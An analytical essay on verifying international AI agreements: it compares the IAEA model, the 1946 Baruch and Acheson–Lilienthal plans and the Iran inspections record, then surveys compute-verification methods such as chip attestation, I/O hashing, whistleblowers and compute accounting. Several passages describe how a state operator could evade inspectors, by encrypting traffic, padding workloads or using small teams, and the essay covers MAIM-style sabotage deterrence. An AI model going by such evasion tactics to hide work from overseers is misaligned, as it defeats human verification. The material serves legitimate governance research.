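# International Verification of AI Agreements with Enforcement Left to States

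## Verification, judgement and enforcement as separate jobs

International verification of AI agreements means gathering and checking evidence of whether states are following the rules they have accepted on AI development. Some proposals would give this work to an international inspectorate with no power to punish. The inspectorate would establish whether a state had complied, and other states would decide how to respond to a breach. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and some scholars have suggested it as a possible template. According to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, the agency conducts technical research and inspections and evaluates evidence. It can make recommendations to the United Nations Security Council and to its member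 states, but it has no authority to intervene itself.

### Four jobs and three ways to share them out

Drafters who want an agreement to have consequences must assign four jobs. Someone collects evidence by visiting sites, reading instruments, counting machines or studying satellite pictures. Someone judges that evidence and issues a finding, an official conclusion that a state has complied, has not complied, or cannot be judged on the available evidence. Someone chooses a response, which may be anything from a protest to trade restrictions to an air strike, and someone carries it out. Inside a country, these are roughly the jobs of the police, the jury, the sentencing judge and the prison service, all under one government. There is no such government between countries, so the drafters have to decide separately who does each job.

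Keeping the jobs apart also makes it easier to see where an agreement broke down. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects for the treaty banning such weapons, is built much like the IAEA. In 2021, as Wasil recounts, its members held Syria in violation of the treaty and suspended Syria's privileges in the organisation. Stricter measures needed the approval of the Security Council, where each of five permanent members can veto a decision, and Russia stood by Syria. The evidence and the judgement were already in place, so better inspectors would not have fixed the failure, which lay in choosing a response. Three years later the United States itself judged that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, chose sanctions as the response and imposed them, while the OPCW opened no official investigation.

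Most proposals for AI fall under one of three arrangements. Under a central authority, one international body both verifies and enforces, by force if necessary. Under a divided design, an international body verifies and states enforce. The third arrangement, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, has no international body at its core. Rival states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like such an attempt.

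| Job | Central authority | Divided design | Mutual sabotage (MAIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | The authority | The inspectorate | Each state's spies, and any inspection that rivals concede |
| Judge it | The authority | The inspectorate | Each state for itself |
| Choose a response | The authority | States, after the inspectorate refers a breach to them | Each state for itself |
| Carry it out | The authority | States | Each state, by sabotage |

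Real proposals don't fit neatly into one column. Hendrycks and colleagues list four things that would make MAIM more stable: espionage, verification, sabotage and joint off-switches. A state can carry out espionage and sabotage alone, but verification needs an agreement about information. A joint off-switch needs an agreement about force, which is a step towards a central authority. So a government could start in the right-hand column and move left one job at a time.

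### Why the proposals centre on chips

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements would have inspectors monitor large concentrations of AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run their systems. Some would create an "IAEA for AI" to monitor chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Inspectors can count, tag and track chips more easily than algorithms and data, which are intangible and easy to copy. Monitoring chips is also easier because few companies can make the advanced ones and most of the world's AI computing power sits in large data centres.

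The other half of the case is that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 per cent between the amount of computation used on a model and its performance on standard tests. They add that the "scaling laws", which describe how performance improves with more computation, have held as computation grew by a factor of a thousand trillion. Leading AI companies also spend far more on computing than on researchers or data. If all this is right, whoever knows where the big clusters are and how they are being used knows roughly who could be building the most powerful systems.

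Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) reasoned the same way about uranium in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They were encouraged that uranium was the only substance found in nature in any abundance that could sustain a chain reaction. If atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron, they wrote, protecting against its misuse would be vastly more difficult. AI's need for chips offers a similar but weaker basis for control. The same machines that could train a dangerous system also run everyday consumer services, so locating a data centre reveals very little about its purpose. Computation correlates strongly with test scores, but this doesn't establish how much computation a dangerous system needs, and that amount can fall as methods improve. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for a "far future" in which AI development needs fewer computational resources or less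 centralisation. An inspectorate built around large clusters would then be monitoring the wrong facilities.

### The choice in 1946

The question of who should verify, judge and enforce first came up over the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the new United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and in Washington a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, began to prepare the American position. Its technical work fell to a board of five consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. The resulting Acheson–Lilienthal report appeared in March.

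The consultants first considered a treaty outlawing the bomb, policed by an international inspectorate, and unanimously rejected it. Many of the steps towards a bomb are also steps towards peaceful atomic power, so if nations kept their own plants, only the owner's good faith would stop a power programme from producing a weapon. Barnard and colleagues estimated that guarding one diffusion plant, a factory that separates out the uranium usable in bombs, would take 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, including scientists and probably students, in a foreign country where they were unwelcome. The consultants doubted that able people would take such a job. They also thought that a body which only inspected would fall behind the technology and fail to recognise a new kind of factory. They considered the political objection more serious than the technical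 ones. Rival nations running dangerous plants would suspect each other whatever the inspectors reported, and the suspicion would push them towards secret work.

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous plants out of national hands. An Atomic Development Authority would own and run everything from the uranium supply to the production of bomb material, and would leave the safe activities to nations and companies. Inspection would be much simpler because any national plant of the dangerous kind would be a breach, whatever its purpose. The consultants wanted "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" early enough for other nations, "alone or in concert", to act. The closing section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in Atomic Archive's text, considers the worst case, in which a nation seizes the Authority's plants on its own soil. The seizure would be a plain sign of warlike intent. Since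 the Authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, the other nations would have facilities within reach and could start to arm as well.

The consultants did not specify a penalty or name anyone to impose one. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, attributes the omission to the drafters' wish to avoid terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. The plan in effect divided the jobs, with an unusually strong international role. The Authority would own mines and factories and employ the best atomic scientists, but states would still decide how to respond to a breach.

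Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the American proposal, accepted the ownership scheme but thought it left out the main thing, punishment. In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for penalties, settled in advance, for five kinds of violation, including illegal possession of a bomb, seizure of the Authority's plants and wilful interference with its work. The UN Charter allowed penalties only if all five great powers agreed, and Baruch wanted an exception for this one subject: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate" their promises on atomic energy.

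Baruch argued that if a country seized one of the Authority's plants, other governments would not have enough time to debate what to do. A country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but one that seized a plant might need only twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had considered the same seizure and thought other nations would have enough warning to react. Baruch and the consultants disagreed about how quickly a group of states can reach a decision, which engineering facts cannot settle.

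Baruch's plan is the nearest thing in the historical record to a central authority. He wanted penalties to be immediate and certain, and he suggested that individuals might answer for violations as at Nuremberg, but he did not say who would act against a great power that broke the rules.

The plan was warmly received in public, but delegates privately called its veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal. A US diplomatic telegram signed by Smith (1946) summarises it as a ban on making and using atomic weapons, with existing stocks to be destroyed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* publishes documents from Stalin's files that show what followed. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to be against verification altogether. Late that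 month Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, attacked the American plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In November he got Stalin's approval to offer permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, inside the Security Council system.

The UN commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko objected that the plan violated the Charter and did away with the veto (Kihss, 1946). The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, but never received that approval. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had exploded its own nuclear device (Wu, 1972).

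A plan that kept the veto might well have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The episode therefore doesn't prove that great powers will accept inspectors and refuse punishment, but Molotov's November offer suggests they might. It included inspectors and left the response to a body in which the Soviet Union held a veto, which is close to the arrangement the world ended up with.

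### What the IAEA kept, and where it sits

The IAEA was founded in 1957. It kept two parts of the 1946 plans, international inspectors and the duty to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. It dropped international ownership of the dangerous plants, the international monopoly on research into atomic explosives, and penalties that could not be vetoed. When the agency concludes that a state has broken its commitments, the matter can go to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

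The IAEA does more or less what Lilienthal's board had thought hopeless, since it inspects plants that nations own. But the board's verdict applies only partly to the IAEA, because the board was judging a scheme in which every nation gave up the bomb and inspection was the only protection. The IAEA verifies compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. Its inspectors mostly watch the states that renounced them, and someone has always had the means to react to what the inspectors find.

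Hendrycks and colleagues put this history into a table of AI policies under low, medium and high control. In the row for weapons of mass destruction, the example of low control is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspectorate. The IAEA and the OPCW are medium, and the Baruch Plan is high. They write, "We consistently recommend the medium control option". In other rows, low control means AI development without restrictions, and high control means a pause, or a single state with a monopoly on dangerous systems. They regard a purely voluntary pause as unworkable, partly because it would lack verification and partly because they expect states to renege unless a threat of force backs the treaty.

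The table is a classification and includes no argument that the middle works best. The Baruch Plan never operated, so the high column has no record to compare. MAIM is in the medium column with the IAEA, although MAIM leaves every job to individual states and the IAEA has an international body for verification and judgement. "Control" also combines how strict the rules are with who enforces them, and these can vary separately. A treaty could halt all large-scale AI training, about as strict a rule as anyone has proposed, and still leave every response to violations to national governments. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan similarly combined heavy international ownership with no international punishment.

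Supporters of separating verification, judgement and enforcement in AI agreements make two claims that need testing. The first is that the separation keeps power dispersed, because inspectors without soldiers cannot become a world government. But power may simply go to whichever states are strong enough to act on a finding. The second is that punishment need not depend on the whim of those states. Baruch proposed abolishing the veto to solve that problem, but he could not get agreement. Supporters still have to show that states can commit to responding predictably while keeping control of both the decision and the use of force.

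## Findings, sanctions and air strikes in the case of Iran

Iran is the longest-running test of an inspectorate that can find violations but cannot punish them. IAEA inspectors began investigating its nuclear programme in 2002. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, turns inspectors' reports into official findings. It has since twice found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, which requires Iran to declare its nuclear material and let the agency check it. Other states have responded with negotiations, UN sanctions, a deal that lifted the sanctions, the return of those sanctions and two bombing campaigns. By the autumn of 2026, inspectors could visit only one site in Iran, a power station.

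### Four years from disclosure to sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group said at a press conference that Iran had built nuclear facilities without reporting them to the IAEA. Some of its claims proved accurate. The public alarm came from this group rather than from the IAEA, and former American officials later said that Washington had already known of at least some of the activity. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a history written for the US Congress, the IAEA began to investigate in autumn 2002, and its inspectors visited the sites in February 2003.

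By November 2003 the agency had uncovered much of Iran's secret nuclear work. Mohamed ElBaradei, then its head, told the Board that Iran had imported uranium, enriched some of it and separated plutonium, all without reporting it. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can make lightly enriched uranium for power stations and highly enriched uranium for bombs.

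The Board then waited 22 months to issue a finding because of negotiations with Iran. In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment voluntarily and to accept an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors demand more information and visit more places. The Board held back until that deal broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed uranium conversion, the chemical step before enrichment. On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, citing breaches that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003.

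Even then the Board gave Iran more time. Iran announced in January 2006 that it would resume research on centrifuges, and on 4 February, 19 weeks after the finding, the Board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council moved faster, issuing a non-binding statement on 29 March. Later that year it made the suspension of enrichment compulsory in Resolution 1696 and imposed the first sanctions in Resolution 1737. More sanctions followed in Resolutions 1747 (2007), 1803 (2008) and 1929 (2010), while Resolution 1835 (2008) only restated the earlier demands. No permanent member vetoed any of these resolutions.

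The first sanctions came about four years after the press conference, and the Security Council had the case for less than one of those years. Iran ignored most of what the resolutions demanded. Two days after the referral, it also announced that it would stop applying the additional protocol. The inspectors could therefore see less of Iran because states had acted on their work.

### The 2015 deal and the reversed veto

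In July 2015 Iran signed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched gas and use no more than 5,060 centrifuges for enrichment, all at one plant. It also disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons, and applied the additional protocol again. On 16 January 2016, after the IAEA had verified the required steps, the Council's earlier resolutions lapsed. States lifted sanctions on the basis of that verification.

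Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA reported what it measured, and a joint commission of the parties monitored implementation but did not rule on compliance. Each government judged compliance for itself, and under the snapback rule one government's judgement was enough to restore UN sanctions.

Under Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the deal, any participating state could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance". The Council then had to consider, within 30 days, a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If the draft failed, for lack of votes or because of a veto, the old sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days. A veto normally protects the accused state by blocking a penalty, but under snapback it could only block continued relief. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning,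 and the United States, Britain or France could each bring them back alone.

In 1946 Baruch asked for an exception to the veto and never got it. The drafters of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal kept the veto but had the Security Council vote on continuing sanctions relief, so a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. They did not require an IAEA finding, so one participating government's belief that Iran was significantly failing to meet its commitments was enough to start the process. They also set the mechanism to expire in 2025.

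### American withdrawal and the second finding

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the deal and reimpose its own sanctions. Iran was meeting its obligations at the time, and the IAEA, the UN, the European Union and the remaining parties all reported this until July 2019. The strongest party left even though the inspectors had done their job and their findings were favourable, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that a trusted inspectorate will steer what states do.

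From July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another, arguing that a clause let it stop meeting its commitments if sanctions were renewed. The US government agreed with this reading, but Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, did not. Iran claimed to have exhausted the deal's procedure for settling disputes, and the three European governments invoked it in January 2020, but the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that any government ever acted under it.

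Inspectors began to lose track of Iran's nuclear program in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the additional protocol and the extra monitoring under the deal. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras kept recording, but the agency would get the recordings only if Iran returned to the deal. In June 2021 an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj damaged some of this equipment, and Iran removed the cameras there. A year later the Board passed a resolution pressing Iran to cooperate, and Iran had the agency remove all the monitoring equipment it had installed for the deal. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, reports that the agency has lost "continuity of knowledge" of Iran's centrifuges, meaning the unbroken record of what exists and where, and cannot restore it.

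Inspectors could still count uranium at the plants Iran had declared. They estimated the stock enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025 and had verified all but 8 kilograms of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent, and getting there from 60 per cent takes little further enrichment.

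The second finding concerned much older material. The agency had reported since 2019 that it had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have planted them, and accused the agency of relying on false documents from Israel. Between June 2020 and November 2024 the Board passed five resolutions asking for answers. In the last, it ordered a full assessment by spring 2025, which Grossi delivered on 31 May. He concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, that these places had belonged to an organised programme lasting until the early 2000s, and that the agency could not tell what had happened to the material.

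On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a Reuters dispatch on MyJoyOnline. In its resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. It also postponed the report to the Security Council and supported the talks under way between Washington and Tehran. Iran announced the same day that it would open a new enrichment plant.

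### What the bombing did to inspection

Israel began bombing on 13 June, and IAEA inspectors cancelled a visit planned for that day to the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The United States attacked three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the strikes ended two days later. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). No inspector has yet seen the new plant. In June 2026 the agency still did not know its precise location, and in November it told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

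The inspectors stopped work when the attacks began, for their own safety and with Iran's agreement, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran complained that the IAEA had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). On the first day of the attacks, Grossi had told the Board that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances, and had cited resolutions under which such attacks breach international law. Iran wanted more than this general rule, but an inspectorate will struggle to satisfy either side when both the attacker and the attacked are members.

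A smaller incident from that spring shows how war can make a routine inspection look more suspicious. After visiting the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May 2025, two IAEA inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing its interior to Vienna. The agency returned them within two weeks and expressed regret. In June, bombs hit Fordow, and in August Iran withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors. In his September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Grossi called the withdrawal unjustified and wrote that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security. That may well be true, but it is unlikely to reassure a government that has just lost the plant.

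Inspectors regained some access for a time. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, including reports on the bombed sites. The IAEA (2025) reported that by 19 November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities. They had not reached the bombed ones, where most of the worrying uranium had been.

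### Snapback used, and disputed

The United States had tried to use the mechanism once before. In August 2020 Mike Pompeo, then Secretary of State, notified the Council that Iran was in breach. The Council's president replied that the United States had left the deal and so could not use the mechanism. Most members agreed, and the UN Secretary-General declined to proceed. The mechanism was designed to work automatically, but it had stalled over whether the United States still counted as a participant. Pompeo still declared the sanctions back in force, and the next administration reversed him.

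Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025, a few weeks before the mechanism was due to expire. A draft to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the whole arrangement to April 2026 failed on 26 September. The old sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the notification.

China, Iran and Russia rejected the result. In a letter of 18 October they argued that the three European governments had no standing because they had stopped performing the deal and had not exhausted its dispute procedure. The complaint about the procedure is weak, since the Europeans had invoked it five years earlier without result. The complaint about performance is harder to dismiss, because the Council had rejected the American attempt at snapback in 2020 on a related ground. No court had the authority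 to settle either question. Iran maintained in June 2026 that the old resolutions no longer bound it. Snapback had prevented a veto of the decision, but it could not make governments that denied the decision's validity carry it out.

It also undid the progress inspectors had made since the Cairo agreement. On 20 November 2025 the Board told Grossi to report on Iran's compliance with the revived resolutions. Iran ended the agreement that day, blaming both snapback and the Board's resolution.

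### War, a memorandum and a referral in 2026

In February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva. Grossi attended on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. A mediator reported progress, but the talks ended without a deal, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The agency stopped all verification. In the months that followed, it could inspect only one of Iran's 22 declared facilities, the Bushehr nuclear power station, starting with a visit in early June.

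A ceasefire came in April, and in mid-June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding that opened 60 days of talks. According to JNS's *Grossi* (2026), its eighth clause said the parties would agree on a mechanism for disposing of the enriched uranium, with Iran at least diluting it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA". The two warring states had thus given the inspectorate a role in the settlement but left what it would be allowed to do for later.

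Within days, the United States and Iran disagreed about what they had signed, according to the Associated Press's *A U.S.-Iran dispute over nuclear inspections clouds work* (2026). Trump claimed "100% inspection". Iran ruled out inspections at the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). Grossi pointed to the text and argued that nobody can supervise without inspecting. He had the stronger argument about what supervision means, but he could not make Iran admit inspectors. The memorandum then collapsed over a separate dispute about control of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

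On 9 September 2026 the Board sent its June 2025 finding to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The UK government argued in the debate that more than a year of extra time had not improved Iran's cooperation (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Russia and China, which can veto any new sanctions, voted against. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

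| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| First reports of undeclared activity | August 2002 | November 2019 |
| Board finds non-compliance | 24 September 2005 | 12 June 2025 |
| Board refers Iran to the Security Council | 4 February 2006 | 9 September 2026 |
| Time from finding to referral | Under 5 months | 15 months |
| Security Council | Binding demands and sanctions the same year | Russia and China able to block new measures |

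There had been no progress by early December. Bushehr was the only site that inspectors had visited in the last quarter, and the four Western sponsors told the Board in November that no technical obstacle prevented the agency from visiting the others. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, Trump no longer thought a deal necessary, and on 4 December he said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense", as CBS News reported in *Live Updates*.

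Both sides have a point about access. Military attacks stopped inspections immediately in June 2025 and again in February 2026. Iran's decisions then kept inspections from resuming in full, although the IAEA holds that no circumstances entitle a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. But Iran has an obvious reason not to tell the IAEA where its surviving uranium is, since the United States sits on the agency's Board. The IAEA's standard is to be able to detect the loss of roughly one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. It has not checked Iran's stock, which would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further, for almost eighteen months.

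### Did the finding lead to the strikes?

The timing of the Board's June 2025 finding does not establish that it was a pretext for war. That reading extends the view of Iranian officials, who present the Board as a political tool of the Western powers. The main evidence for it is that Israel attacked the next day, and the United States, which had co-sponsored a resolution in support of its own talks with Iran, joined in ten days later. But the Board had ordered the underlying assessment seven months earlier, with a deadline, so the date followed from its calendar, though Israel could have used the same calendar to time its attack. The Board also withheld the referral, which would be odd if it were preparing the legal ground for an attack. The Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna defended its support for the finding on the merits and hoped that Iran would respond in good faith.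 Establishing a pretext would require evidence that Israeli or American leaders relied on the finding when they decided to attack.

A second view is that the finding had nothing to do with the strikes. Israel could not have prepared a twelve-day air campaign overnight, so it must have been planning before the Board voted. In the other two cases, the 2005 finding led to sanctions but no bombing, and the February 2026 attack came without any new finding. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that a finding is neither necessary nor sufficient for force. I find this view more plausible than the pretext reading, with one reservation.

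The inspectors' measurements were public, so any government considering an attack would have known that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium close to weapons grade. Those measurements may have mattered even if the Board's legal verdict changed nothing.

The remaining view is that verification worked and states failed to respond in the ways they had agreed. The record from 2016 onwards supports this fairly well. The United States left the deal even though inspectors had confirmed that Iran was complying. Inspectors then tracked Iran's growing stock of enriched uranium almost to the kilogram, while the deal's dispute procedure sat idle. Israel attacked the day after the Board gave Iran time to answer.

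Verification only partly worked in Iran. An exile group revealed the hidden sites in 2002 without help from the inspectors. The agency has little authority to look for weapons research that involves no nuclear material. It spent more than five years asking about the uranium particles without getting a satisfactory answer, and after 2021 it could not say how many centrifuges Iran had.

Verification and response were also less separate in practice than on paper. Inspectors gained access when states offered Iran something, in the 2003 bargain and the 2015 deal, and lost it after the 2006 referral, the Board's 2022 resolution, snapback and both bombing campaigns. Iran had its own reasons to deter censure, and a handful of episodes can't show what it would have done otherwise. But an inspectorate without force of its own depends on the consent of the state it inspects, and other states can erode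 that consent without consulting the inspectors.

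## What inspectors could certify about AI development

In Iran, inspectors were much better at measuring what the state had declared than at finding what it had hidden. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem, with less physical evidence. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect years later, but a chip keeps no lasting trace of a finished computation unless someone recorded it.

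### Four claims in one finding

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out what a finding on AI would have to establish. They start from the IAEA's practice of asking whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Companies and governments would declare, in confidence, which large clusters of AI chips they own and what they run on them. A finding of compliance would then assert that:

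- the chips did the work that the operator declared;
- that work kept to the rules, for instance because the developer ran the required safety tests before releasing a model;
- the declared clusters did no other large job;
- no large undeclared cluster exists.

If all four claims are true, nobody has committed a large breach. Anyone who wants to cheat needs only one of them to be false, and will choose the one that inspectors are least able to check. Excellent instruments in known data centres are therefore of little use if inspectors cannot find hidden data centres.

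"Large" here means thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and important work happens at smaller scales. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half the algorithmic innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Inspectors might therefore be able to certify that a country had trained no giant model, but not that nobody there was inventing a cheaper way to train one.

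Some treaties would need fewer than four claims. Inspectors would only have to look for undeclared clusters to check a cap on the number of chips a state owns, or confirm that a particular workload ran to check a promise to run it. In both cases they would be checking technical rules, and a model can stay under a computing limit or pass a test and still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues leave the writing of better rules to others.

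### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the ways of checking these claims into six layers, three that use hardware and three that rely on people. Each layer, if fully built, could support all four claims, so a regime with several layers would have backups.

AI chips could sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. A feature called secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, would stop the operator from quietly switching off this record-keeping. This approach would give inspectors a fuller view than any other layer of verification, and some versions could also block forbidden work. But the operator has physical control of the chips, and its government may have influence over the firms that made them. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Nvidia and others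 already sell chips with some of these features, but Baker and colleagues think these are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost around $120 billion.

Network taps are separate devices that log a sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors would compare the log with the traffic that the declared work should have produced. An operator could encrypt the traffic and withhold the key, or route it over links that the taps don't reach. To reach every link, engineers would have to redesign proprietary hardware next to or inside the chip package.

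*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes an easier place for the tap, on the cables between the data centre and the outside world. A device there would compute hashes of all the data passing through them. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. If the inspectors later questioned a batch, the operator would have to produce data matching its hash for a check in a secure facility. The operator could also see every bit sent to the inspectors, so neither side would have to trust a processor the other controlled.

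Inspectors would need to check only some of the records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who misreports one record in a thousand, however many records there are. The design exists only on paper, though they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It also has a narrower aim than a tap between chips. The device would make it hard to send the results of a secret job out through the cables, but an operator could still run the job inside the building. Someone would also have to guard the doors so that nobody carried the results out.

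Analogue sensors would measure chips' power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions from outside. Inspectors would also re-run random segments of the declared work on chips they trust. To hide a job, an operator could pad its code with useless operations to account for the extra power use, or design the job to look like the declared one. The sensors could be simple, but precise readings might require one per chip, or millions in total, and researchers haven't fully worked out how to analyse the results.

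The remaining layers depend on how hard it is to keep many people quiet. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254. A whistleblower programme would let some employees see part of what their employer had declared and report falsehoods privately. Governments could set one up quickly. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families. A violator would respond by using a small, loyal team and watching it closely.

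Interviews may catch people who never meant to disclose anything, when their answers contradict a colleague's. The treaty banning chemical weapons already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Interviewees can rehearse a story, though, and scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the suspect's consent, and they have often alerted the IAEA to violations. But counter-intelligence can block their efforts, and even when it doesn't, other governments may be unable to check the agencies' evidence, as the IAEA found when Iran accused it of relying on false documents from Israel.

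States could soon use human sources and spies, without knowing how well they would work. Hardware that might give more precise answers can't yet withstand a determined adversary. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the great majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research. They also argued that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, since inspectors allowed into a data centre can count chips and install cameras today. Methods that rely on people may weaken as hardware methods mature. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect, which would leave fewer people who could talk.

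### Compute accounting

Inspectors could use compute accounting to certify that a declared cluster ran no large jobs other than those it reported. The data centre keeps a register of the jobs its chips run. Inspectors test whether the register is accurate, then check whether enough chip-hours remain unaccounted for to hide a violation.

The simplest of the three methods that Baker and colleagues describe assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently:

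*chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (a chip's theoretical operations per hour × efficiency)*

Suppose that 10,000 chips run for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours. Each chip can in theory perform 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, and the inspectors judge that a well-run training job achieves half that rate. The operator declares one training run of 1.44 × 10²⁵ operations, which should have taken 8 million chip-hours. The other 2 million chip-hours are unaccounted for, and they are enough for a further 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

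Whether the gap matters depends on the rule. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The missing hours could conceal a breach of the lowest limit but fall far short of the highest. The operator may also reply that its engineers only managed 40 per cent efficiency, which, if true, means the declared run used all 10 million chip-hours and nothing is missing. Real efficiency varies from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the job, the hardware and the engineering. Inspectors will accuse inefficient operators of cheating if they assume that everyone is efficient, but may miss a hidden run if they accept the operator's figure.

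Baker and colleagues offer two other methods. Inspectors could estimate the total number of operations from power use and limit how many the operator may attribute to repeated calculations. But a chip's energy use per operation depends on what it is doing, so this estimate would be uncertain. Inspectors could also check that power use over time matches the pattern expected of the declared job, although an operator might fit the same job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the pattern. Combining methods would help, because a trick that defeats the efficiency estimate may change the power pattern.

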